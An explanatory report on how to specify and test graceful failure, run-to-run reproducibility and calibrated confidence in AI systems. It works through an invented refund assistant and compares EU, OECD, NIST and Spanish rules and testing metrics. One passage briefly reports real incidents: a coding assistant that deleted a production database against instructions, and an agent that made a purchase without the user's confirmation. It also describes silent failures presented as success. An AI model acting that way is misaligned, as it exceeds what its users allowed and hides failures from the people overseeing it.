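# Graceful failure, reproducibility and calibrated confidence as requirements on AI systems: how to measure and enforce them

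## The three properties and where the demand for them came from

Policymakers and safety engineers ask for three properties in artificial intelligence (AI) systems in addition to accuracy: graceful failure, reproducibility and calibrated confidence. A system fails gracefully if it limits the harm and makes the failure visible when it cannot do its task properly. Its results are reproducible if they agree when the same tester or a different one submits the same input again, possibly on other hardware or with another provider. A system's confidence is its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its answer or action is right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the success rate, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

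All three properties were developed in other fields before they were applied to AI. Aircraft designers worked out how a machine should behave when part of it breaks, measurement scientists defined what it means to repeat a result, and weather forecasters learned to check their stated probabilities against the weather. AI developers have mostly reported accuracy instead. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) object that average accuracy measures what a system is capable of, not whether it will work correctly and without unacceptable side effects each time someone relies on it.

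### A refund assistant that is right 90% of the time

In this invented example, a shop puts an AI assistant in charge of refund requests. The assistant reads each customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the shop's refund policy, and either pays the refund or refuses it. Before launch, the staff collect 1,000 past requests and agree on the right decision for each. The assistant decides 900 of them correctly.

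The core of such an assistant is a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

A setting called temperature controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. At temperature 1 the software draws with those probabilities, so two runs of the same request disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and disagreement falls to 26%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should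 end the variation but in practice often does not.

The assistant is an agent because, besides answering questions, it uses software tools over several steps to look up orders and move money. The 1,000 requests are a small benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers that anyone can use to score a system.

### What happens in the other hundred cases

Suppose that in some of the hundred wrong cases the order database timed out, and the assistant, with no order to go on, refused the refund and wrote to the customer that the return period had expired. The shop's log shows a closed case. This is a silent failure, one that the system presents as success or does not report. Now change one thing. The database times out as before, but the assistant writes that it cannot find the order, pays nothing and passes the case to an employee. It still has not decided the request correctly,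 so the score stays at 900 of 1,000, and yet the customer and the shop are both much better off. (Engineers also speak of "fail-silent" components, meaning ones that stop producing output when they break. That is nearly the opposite of a silent failure in the sense used here.)

In a real case close to the invented one, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which agents went beyond giving wrong information and took wrong actions. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite being instructed not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An accuracy score counts each of these failures as one error, the same as a formatting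 mistake.

A system's fallback is what it does instead of its normal task. It can stop, hand over to a person, or continue with reduced function. Safety engineers distinguish between fail-safe and fail-operational designs. A fail-safe system enters a state in which it can do little harm, as a train does when its air brakes clamp on after the pressure line breaks. A fail-operational system continues the task using whatever still works. The choice depends on whether the system can reach a harmless state. A train can reach one by stopping on the track, but an aircraft ten metres above a runway in fog has no harmless state to switch to.

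The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore written precise definitions for automatic landing. Under EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022), a landing system is fail-operational if, after a failure, the remaining part can complete the approach, flare and landing. Typical arrangements include two autopilots with built-in monitoring, one of which still works after a failure, and three autopilots, two of which still work and can check each other. After the first failure, the system counts only as fail-passive. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the rules that follow it require a fail-passive system to detect and neutralise all but extremely remote faults before they noticeably disturb the flight path. The system may then disengage and leave the pilot to land or climb away.

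The right fallback can also change in the middle of a task. Manufacturers of fail-operational aircraft set an "alert height" of at least 30 metres. If a required backup system fails above that height, the crew normally abandon the approach; below it, they ignore the failure and land. Similarly, the refund assistant can stop harmlessly before it sends the money. If it stops after the bank transfer but before updating the order record, the shop's records will not show the payment, and the next person to open the case may pay again.

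Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and then abstains or escalates to a person. Accuracy scores do not reflect this. Their view seems right for a single case, but a whole system needs a limit on how often it abstains or escalates. An assistant that passed all 1,000 requests to the staff would never fail silently, but it would be of no use to the shop.

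### The same requests a second time

Suppose the shop runs the 1,000 requests again, and the assistant again decides 900 correctly. If it gets the same 100 wrong, every customer gets the same decision as before. If each request carries an independent 10% risk of error, about 180 customers get a different decision (1,000 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the second run's errors all fall on requests that the first run got right, 200 customers get a different decision. Accuracy is 90% in every case. Rabanser and colleagues likewise point out that accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

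If the same hundred requests always fail, the staff can look for what they have in common, such as gift cards, and handle those requests by hand. They can't do this if the errors are random, because there is no pattern to find. But an assistant that wrongly refuses every gift-card refund is perfectly reproducible on those requests, so agreement between runs is no evidence that the answers are right.

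Metrologists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility, while AI policy tends to use one word for both. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and all measurements are made close together in time. Reproducibility conditions let such things vary, including the location and the operators. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French university AgroParisTech, also describes an intermediate case, in which the procedure and location stay the same over a long period while calibrations, operators and instruments may change.

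For the assistant, repeatability is tested by sending the same request twice within a minute with every setting unchanged. Reproducibility in the wide sense means that an outside tester, perhaps running the same model on another provider's machines, gets the same results as the shop. A shop that rents its model by the request often falls between the two, since the provider can change hardware or software while the shop changes nothing. Repeatability for AI systems is therefore best understood as covering cases where nothing *under the tester's control* has changed.

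### Confidence that matches, and confidence that separates

If the assistant attaches a confidence figure to each decision, those figures can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate. Discrimination is how far right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Four invented versions of the assistant, each correct on 900 requests, show that the figures can be good on either measure and poor on the other.

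| Confidence attached | Right at that confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all 1,000 decisions | 900 of 1,000 | Perfect | None |
| 99% to all 1,000 decisions | 900 of 1,000 | 9 points too high | None |
| 60% to the right decisions, 50% to the wrong ones | 900 of 900; 0 of 100 | Poor | Perfect |
| 97% to 800 decisions, 62% to 200 | 776 of 800; 124 of 200 | Perfect | Partial |

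The version that gives every decision 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because the shop cannot tell which requests to check. With the version in the last row, the shop can send the 200 low-confidence decisions to an employee, who will find 76 of the 100 errors there. The version that reports 60% and 50% would let staff find every error, but only if someone had first noticed that the decisions marked 60% are always correct. A customer who took the 60% at face value would be badly misled.

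### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission brought the three demands together in policy. In 2018 it set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 18 December 2018 and listed ten requirements, including "robustness" and "safety". The group wanted robust systems to produce results that independent evaluators could confirm, and to be consistent across situations, computational frameworks and input data. It conceded that the complexity and non-determinism of many AI systems make this difficult. It defined accuracy partly in terms of "an AI's confidence" but didn't explain what the confidence was for. It also asked for a fallback plan, such as switching from a statistical to a rule-based procedure or asking for a human operator before continuing.

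The consultation drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019 with seven requirements instead of ten. One of them, "technical robustness and safety", has four parts: resilience to attack and security, fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Calibrated confidence is not among these headings, nor is it in the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, which mentions a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

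The full text does include the demand, in one sentence under accuracy that was not in the December draft. The group wrote that where occasional wrong predictions are unavoidable, it is important that the system can indicate how likely the errors are. One sentence is a weak basis for a requirement, and this one is ambiguous. A developer could comply by printing "wrong in 10% of cases" on the product or by having the system attach a separate figure to each answer, but only separate figures would help the shop decide which refunds to check.

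Reproducibility also changed between the two versions. In the final text, it describes whether an AI experiment shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions, which a metrologist would call repeatability. The final text omits the draft's requirement of consistency across computational frameworks, which makes the test easier but less informative.

The guidelines were voluntary. Organisations tried out the accompanying assessment list from June to December 2019, and in July 2020 the group issued a revised version as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. By then the European Commission had moved towards legislation. Its White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020 listed possible legal requirements for high-risk applications, which included all three properties in some form. Under these, systems should produce reproducible outcomes, deal adequately with errors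 or inconsistencies in every phase of their life cycle, and be robust and accurate, or "at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy". The EU's AI Act of 2024 grew out of this proposal.

The phrase about reflecting a level of accuracy seems to refer to a single figure for the whole product, and the version of the assistant that attaches 90% to everything would satisfy it. The proposal probably would not have covered the assistant anyway. The Commission wanted to regulate sensitive uses in sectors such as healthcare, transport and energy, and thought that even a hospital's appointment scheduler would not normally be covered. A shop that wants these properties has to write them into its own specification or its contract with the supplier.

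### Requirements that a system can fail

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) commented on the White Paper in *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*. They proposed judging robustness by whether a system copes with errors and attacks in practice.

Aviation offers an example of a rule about results. EASA allows a fail-passive landing system to have failures that cause the loss of automatic landing control below the decision height (the point at which the pilot must see enough to land or else climb away) in no more than one of every thousand approaches. The rule specifies an event and a maximum rate, so evidence can show that a system breaks it. Pan and colleagues similarly ask that any reliability claim about AI include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which expires when those conditions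 change materially.

The question for AI systems is whether each of the three properties can be stated as a requirement that a test could show to be unmet. "The assistant shall have a fallback plan" is too vague to test. A testable version is "When the order database times out, the assistant shall pay nothing, tell the customer that the request is still open and pass it to an employee, in at least 99 of 100 trials." The tester cuts off the database 100 times and counts the trials in which the assistant does all three. For reproducibility, the shop might require that no more than 10 of the 1,000 decisions change when the tester submits every request twice within an hour. For confidence, it might require that at least 95% of the decisions with a confidence of 95% or more are right.

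The figures are arbitrary, and the wording is harder to get right than it looks. An assistant that refused every refund with 50% confidence would meet both the reproducibility and confidence requirements, because it would never change a decision or make a mistake at high confidence.

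## What current rules ask for and what they leave unmeasured

The trial requirements for the refund assistant each combined an event with a number. Rules and guidelines that cover AI in every sector rarely contain either. They also differ in force, usually according to the verb they use. "Shall" imposes a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "may" gives permission. A "shall" without a number still binds a company, but the company and its regulator have to argue about what counts as compliance.

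### Three voluntary texts

In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its 2019 guidelines into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The list covers all three properties. An organisation has to state whether it defined "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors of any origin, whether it tested which conditions affect reproducibility, and whether it has a "proper procedure" for results with a low confidence score.

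"Tested" is the most useful word in the list, because it excludes plans that nobody has tried. But an organisation could answer yes after a single test, even one that went badly.

The glossary comes a little closer to measurement. The group defines reproducibility as the "closeness" of two results obtained from the same input and method, but gives no scale for closeness. It describes a fault-tolerant system as one whose quality falls, if at all, in proportion to the severity of the fault, which a tester could check by causing faults of increasing severity. In its entry on confidence scores, the group assumes that a low score marks a doubtful answer. But one of the invented versions of the shop's assistant attached 99% to every decision. With that version, the shop could write a careful procedure for scores below 70% and truthfully answer yes to the question, even though the procedure would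 never run.

ALTAI is an aid to discussion, so it does not need pass marks. The group invited organisations to pick the questions that suited them and add their own, and it did not guarantee that a system assessed this way complies with any requirement.

Governments made a similar political commitment in the 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Under principle 1.4, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. In a 2024 revision, ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but the organisation expects governments that sign up to do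 their best to follow them.

An override helps only when somebody notices the failure. The shop could satisfy this part of the principle by giving its staff a switch to turn off the assistant, but they would have no reason to use it if the assistant failed silently. The principle doesn't cover reproducibility or stated confidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went further on safe failure in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. To meet MEASURE 2.5, an organisation must show that the system is "valid and reliable" and document how far the results extend beyond the conditions in which developers built it. To meet MEASURE 2.6, the organisation must show that the system's remaining risk is within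 the organisation's risk tolerance and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

The verb "demonstrate" requires evidence, whereas an ALTAI question requires only an answer. Under MEASURE 2.6, safety metrics should also reflect, among other things, response times for failures, which the shop could measure in minutes. The organisation chooses the limit, though, because it sets its own risk tolerance. A system can treat requests beyond its knowledge differently only if it has a signal that identifies them. A confidence figure could be that signal, but neither item requires one.

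Vendors fill such gaps with their own metrics. On its *NIST AI RMF* page, ConstantX offers one of these as evidence for MEASURE 2.5. It reports the result with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. This is better than reporting a bare percentage, but a buyer still could not compare the result with that of a rival that used a different metric.

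NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics concerns safe failure, but the revision could also change the wording of the measurement items, so a contract that relies on them should name version 1.0.

### Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its articles on accuracy and robustness apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These are AI systems in certain regulated products, where a failure could endanger people, and systems for listed uses such as deciding on promotions at work. The shop's refund assistant probably falls into neither group, but its owner can still borrow the articles' wording.

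The central text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", supported by technical and organisational measures. Providers (the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name) "may", but need not, achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

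A provider can therefore comply with Article 15 without any fallback, as long as it takes other measures. "As resilient as possible" doesn't specify how good those measures must be, so a regulator and a provider can always disagree about whether more was possible. The article also classes fail-safe plans as a type of redundancy, although a system with redundancy usually continues its task after a fault and a fail-safe system usually stops.

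The words "reproducibility", "calibration" and "confidence" do not appear in Article 15. The closest phrase to reproducibility is "perform consistently", but "in those respects" limits it to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A refund assistant that makes independent errors on 10% of requests would comply, because its accuracy stays the same from run to run, even though many customers would get a different decision if they submitted the same request again. A regulator might try to require reproducibility using the word "inconsistencies" in the sentence on resilience, but there it seems to mean disturbances that the system has to withstand, such as conflicting data.

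The requirements for accuracy are more precise. Under Article 15, providers must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists the same requirement and adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could change any of these levels. Neither article sets a minimum level for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

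Article 13 gives calibration some indirect support. It requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer can hardly interpret an output marked "90% confident" without knowing how often such answers are right. This reading seems reasonable, but a provider could avoid the problem by not displaying a confidence figure, which would leave the deployer worse off.

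The recitals, which give the reasons for the articles but impose no duties, add an example. According to *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, technical solutions "may include for instance" mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves "certain predetermined boundaries". This is a fair description of graceful failure, but it doesn't specify who sets the boundaries or how often the mechanism has to work.

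Wording copied from these texts should come from the numbered paragraphs. The European Commission's short summary above Article 15 uses "should be resilient" for high-risk systems, where the law uses "shall". The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

| Text | Property | Wording | Metric given | Pass mark given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Graceful failure | Question about "tested failsafe fallback plans" | None | None |
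| ALTAI | Reproducibility | Question about testing which conditions affect it | None | None |
| ALTAI | Confidence | Question about a "proper procedure" for low scores | None | None |
| OECD, principle 1.4 | Graceful failure | People "should" be able to override, repair or decommission the system | None | None |
| NIST, MEASURE 2.5 | Reliability, the nearest to reproducibility | "demonstrated to be valid and reliable" | None | None |
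| NIST, MEASURE 2.6 | Graceful failure | "it can fail safely" | Kinds of metric only, such as response times | The organisation's own risk tolerance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Confidence, indirectly | Deployers "shall" be able to interpret the output | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Graceful failure | "shall" be resilient; "may include backup or fail-safe plans" | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Reproducibility | Not named; "shall" perform consistently | For accuracy only, chosen by the provider | None |
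| AI Act, Article 15 | Calibration | Not named | None | None |
| AI Act, Recital 75 | Graceful failure | "may include" mechanisms to interrupt operation safely | None | None |

### Late standards and later deadlines

The EU's legislators deliberately left the numbers out. In European product law, an act usually states the goal and a technical standard supplies the method. The Commission requests the standard from the European standards bodies and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. A joint committee called JTC 21 is responsible for drafting the standards for the AI Act. Article 15 also instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", but it requires only encouragement and sets no deadline.

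The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. They gave delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons. They did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 15.

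Under a separate rule in the Omnibus, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so some may never have to pass a test. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For software that is updated every few weeks, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

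The Omnibus contains the word "reproducible" in a new prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A system not intended for this is still illegal if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The legislators made reproducibility part of the case against a system, but did not specify how many attempts a tester gets or whether producing such output once in a thousand attempts counts as reproducible.

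By the end of 2026, the standards that could supply such numbers for Article 15 were still at an early stage. EN 18286, a quality management standard written for the Act, was further along. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards authorities issued in July, lists it as published. But EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so a company can follow it closely and still have no agreed way to measure whether its system fails gracefully.

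The standards bodies had planned a combined document on accuracy and robustness, then split it. The *AI trustworthiness framework* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, lists Part 4 of EN 18229, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, as begun on 4 August 2026. This was two days after the high-risk duties were originally supposed to apply and sixteen months before the first of the new deadlines. The committee can presumably reuse text from the combined draft, so the work may be further along than the start date suggests.

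Since the split, a draft's number is not enough to identify it. In December 2025, "prEN 18229-2" meant the combined draft on accuracy and robustness ("pr" marks a draft). By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed a draft on transparency under that number, with logging in Part 1 and human oversight in Part 3. A 2025 contract that requires robustness "in accordance with prEN 18229-2" therefore now refers to the transparency draft. Contracts should give a draft's title and date as well as its number.

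International standards offer some material in the meantime. Portail Qualité counts 44 published standards and 48 in development at ISO and IEC's AI committee. The published ones include the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which include language models. Those in development include ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating the accuracy of language systems, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on functional safety, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. None of the titles on the sheet mentions reproducibility, calibration or confidence, though a standard on testing might well cover all three. Following an ISO standard gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the European bodies adopt the standard and the Commission cites it.

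### How far the Spanish guide goes

National authorities have begun to fill the gap with guidance. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, produced a set of guides during a pilot in which companies tested the Act's requirements under supervision. The robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (10 December 2025), has a chapter on choosing metrics, another on redundancy and backup plans, and an annex on measuring the uncertainty of a model's output. The general texts have no equivalent to that annex. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the Omnibus was law.

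AESIA also works through the example of a system that detects false reports. The main worry is that particular words will change how the system classifies a report. The worst error is to classify a true report as false, because nobody then deals with it properly. The testers take equal numbers of true and false reports and make new versions of each by randomly replacing 5% of the words with others from a broad Spanish vocabulary. They then measure how much the system's answers vary.

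Another tester could repeat this procedure, whereas the AI Act's wording doesn't give testers anything they could repeat. But the 5% sets only how much the testers alter the reports. AESIA expects providers to document the thresholds for their own systems, including the share of verdicts that may change. The method also needs a control in which the testers submit the same unaltered report twice. If 3% of verdicts change in the control and 5% change after the alterations, the new words probably account for only about two percentage points.

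AESIA is stricter than the law on fallbacks. It quotes recital 75 and concludes that, where a provider cannot guarantee robustness, the system "must be prepared to interrupt its operation in a controlled manner". The recital lists such a mechanism only as an example of what solutions "may include for instance". A provider would be wise to follow AESIA's version, but a regulator could enforce it only through the Act's general duty of resilience.

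### Whether the law should fix the metrics

One good reason to leave metrics out of general rules is that systems differ too much to share them. AESIA mentions an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits, but a limit on dose variation is meaningless for a refund assistant. Another is that a poorly chosen metric can reward the wrong system. If the law set only a maximum calibration error, the assistant that attaches 90% to every decision would pass.

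Methods also change, and laws are slow to amend. If legislators had fixed a robustness test in 2019, it would have predated the sale of agents built on language models. Even postponing the AI Act's deadlines took a new regulation. The OECD wanted its text to be "flexible enough to stand the test of time" and advises governments to regulate by outcome.

Without metrics, however, compliance tends to turn into paperwork. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, turns the article into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A system that failed 40% of its tests gets the same yes as one that failed 1%, if both have a report. When metrics are left open, requirements also come to differ between countries. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, describes the national rules that implement OECD principle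 1.4 as a "patchwork" and finds differences even among jurisdictions that impose the same kind of requirement, including on testing. A developer who sells in several of them may have to test the same property in several ways, and a buyer can't compare the results.

The arguments for flexibility justify letting providers choose a metric, but not letting them go without one. Under the AI Act, providers already choose their accuracy metric but have to declare it. Legislators could extend the same duty to fallbacks, repeated runs and confidence without setting a universal threshold, and could require providers to commit to a metric and a pass mark before the test. Some providers would choose easy pass marks, but their customers would at least be able to see that.

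### The parts of a testable requirement

A company can write its own requirement without waiting for legislators. The requirement needs to specify the system version, the operating conditions, the test set, the metric, the pass mark, the statistical certainty and the consequence of failing. If any of these is missing, the supplier and the buyer can disagree about whether the same results are a pass.

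Suppose the shop's contract has a clause modelled on Article 15: "The assistant shall perform consistently." The shop wants this to mean that a customer who sends the same request twice gets the same decision. A testable version could look like this, again with invented figures.

| Part | Wording for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | The model release, instructions, software tools and temperature listed in the annex; the supplier repeats the test after any change |
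| Operating conditions | The supplier's live service on a normal working day, with the second run within an hour of the first |
| Test set | The shop's 1,000 past requests, which the supplier has not seen |
| Metric | The number of requests for which the second decision (pay, refuse or hand over) differs from the first |
| Pass mark | No more than 12 changed decisions |
| Statistical certainty | A system that changes 2% or more of its decisions has less than a 5% chance of passing |
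| Consequence | Until a corrected version passes, the assistant may propose refunds but only an employee may pay them |

The version comes first because the result applies only to that version. If the supplier replaces the model in March, a test from February is no evidence about the assistant customers use in April. The operating conditions matter too, because a supplier that runs the test on a reserved machine at night might get steadier results than customers get on a busy afternoon.

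The metric needs a definition of a changed decision. Here, a switch from "refuse" to "hand over" counts as a change, but a difference in wording between two letters that refuse the same refund does not. A shop that cared about partial refunds would have to include the refund amount in the definition.

The pass mark depends on how certain the testers need to be. If the assistant really changed 2% of its decisions, the testers would expect 20 changes in 1,000 requests, but chance could produce fewer. They would see 12 or fewer in about 4% of tests, and 13 or fewer in more than 6%. Twelve is therefore the highest pass mark that keeps the risk of wrongly passing such a system below 5%. The calculation assumes that the past requests resemble future ones and that changes on different requests are independent.

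The assistant with independent errors would fail this test by a wide margin. An assistant that repeats its errors would pass, so the shop also needs an accuracy requirement for the same two runs, such as at least 880 correct decisions in each.

The consequence of failing the test is the easiest part to forget. Without it, an assistant could change 50 decisions in the test and go on paying refunds while the shop and the supplier negotiate. The shop also has to choose a consequence it can tolerate. If switching the assistant off would leave nobody to handle refunds, managers will be tempted to overlook a failed test. Sending every payment to an employee takes more time but keeps the service running.

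## Measuring and reducing the differences between repeated runs

Two runs can agree in one respect and differ in another, so a consistency requirement has to name what must match. The consistency clause in the shop's contract covers changes in decisions but not in wording. That suits a shop that mainly cares who gets money back, but an auditor who has to establish what the assistant told a customer needs the wording too.

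| What must match | Measure | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit | Share of runs with identical text and identical token probabilities | None |
| The text | Share of requests on which all runs give the same characters | Small shifts in probability |
| The final answer | Share of requests on which all runs give the same answer, once software has extracted it | Wording and reasoning |
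| The decision | Number of requests on which the action changes | Answers that differ but lead to the same action |
| The average score | Spread of accuracy between runs | Any number of changed decisions, if gains and losses balance |

Berk Atil and colleagues measured the agreement rate across N runs separately for raw text (TARr@N) and final answers (TARa@N). According to the summary in *PromptResponse* (2026), they ran five language models on eight sets of tasks with settings meant to remove all randomness, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

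Buyers often don't need repeated runs to produce identical text. In the experiments for *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the requested code at temperature 0, and every version was correct. The versions differed in variable names, layout and comments. A character-by-character test would have treated these differences as a serious problem, though a programmer would consider them harmless.

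For an agent, it usually makes more sense to compare what it did in each run. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 507 business tasks and compares the database at the end of each run with the expected one. A run succeeds only if the agent made every required change and no others. For the refund assistant, this check would catch a second payment that the letter to the customer doesn't mention. But the tester has to restore the database before each run, or the refund will already be paid when the second run starts.

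### Two assistants that are right equally often

An assistant that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect agreement between runs. Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), measure correctness over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents and similar systems, introduced pass^k for work that requires consistency. A customer who asks for a refund normally gets only one decision, and has no automatic test to pick the right one from several attempts.

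Two hypothetical assistants handle the same 1,000 requests. Assistant A has a 0.9 chance of deciding any request correctly, independently each time. Assistant B is always right on 900 of the requests and always wrong on the other 100.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| Requests decided differently in two runs, on average | 180 | 0 |
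| Accuracy of a majority vote over five runs | 99% | 90% |

A's pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 59%, while B's pass^k is 90% for any k. Pass@5 ranks the two in the opposite order, so a supplier who chooses the measure after the test can make either assistant look better. *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats a large gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently. The gap is 41 percentage points for A and zero for B.

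B is no more accurate than A, but its errors recur, so the staff can find and fix them, as with the gift cards. The shop can remove most of A's errors by running each request five times and taking the most common answer, at five times the cost, but this wouldn't help with B. Real systems fall between the two, always failing on some requests and occasionally on others.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises much of the literature for reporting only pass@1, often from one run. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, so it is the same for A and B.

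Testers usually estimate pass^k by running each request n times, where n is at least k, and counting the successes, c. The estimate for each request is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, or C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For pass@k it is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The testers then average the estimates over all requests. If the assistant gets a request right in 9 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 for that request is 126/252, or 50%.

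*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a simpler formula for pass^k, (c/n)^k, which gives 59% for the same request. On average, this formula overestimates pass^k. For assistant A, whose true pass^5 is 59%, it would average about 65% with 10 runs per request and 62% with the 20 runs that the benchmark uses. The difference is small, but a contract with a pass mark of 60% should specify the formula.

### Why identical requests get different answers

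Sampling makes runs differ by design. The software takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random but repeats exactly if it starts from the same value, called a seed. If "approve" has a probability of 0.7, a number below 0.7 selects "approve" and any other number selects "refuse". Setting the temperature to 0 removes this random draw, while fixing the seed makes it give the same number each time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows that two copies of a model with the same weights, input, settings and seed must produce the same text, as long as they compute exactly the same probabilities. Copies running on a commercial server often compute different probabilities.

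The probabilities differ because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero.

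A common explanation for why the order of additions changes between runs is that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, performs many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. When he repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, the result was identical to the last bit every time. The operations that a language model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

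The order of addition changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same refund request might share a chip with two others at three in the morning and with thirty at noon, and the server would then add the same numbers in a different order. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a change in load alone changed a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

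Rounding changes a probability only slightly, so it usually has no visible effect. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. At temperature 0, if the probability of "approve" shifts from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the output can change to "refuse". Sampling with a fixed seed has a similar weakness. If the random draw is 0.6999 and the boundary between two tokens moves from 0.7 to 0.6998, the software selects the other token.

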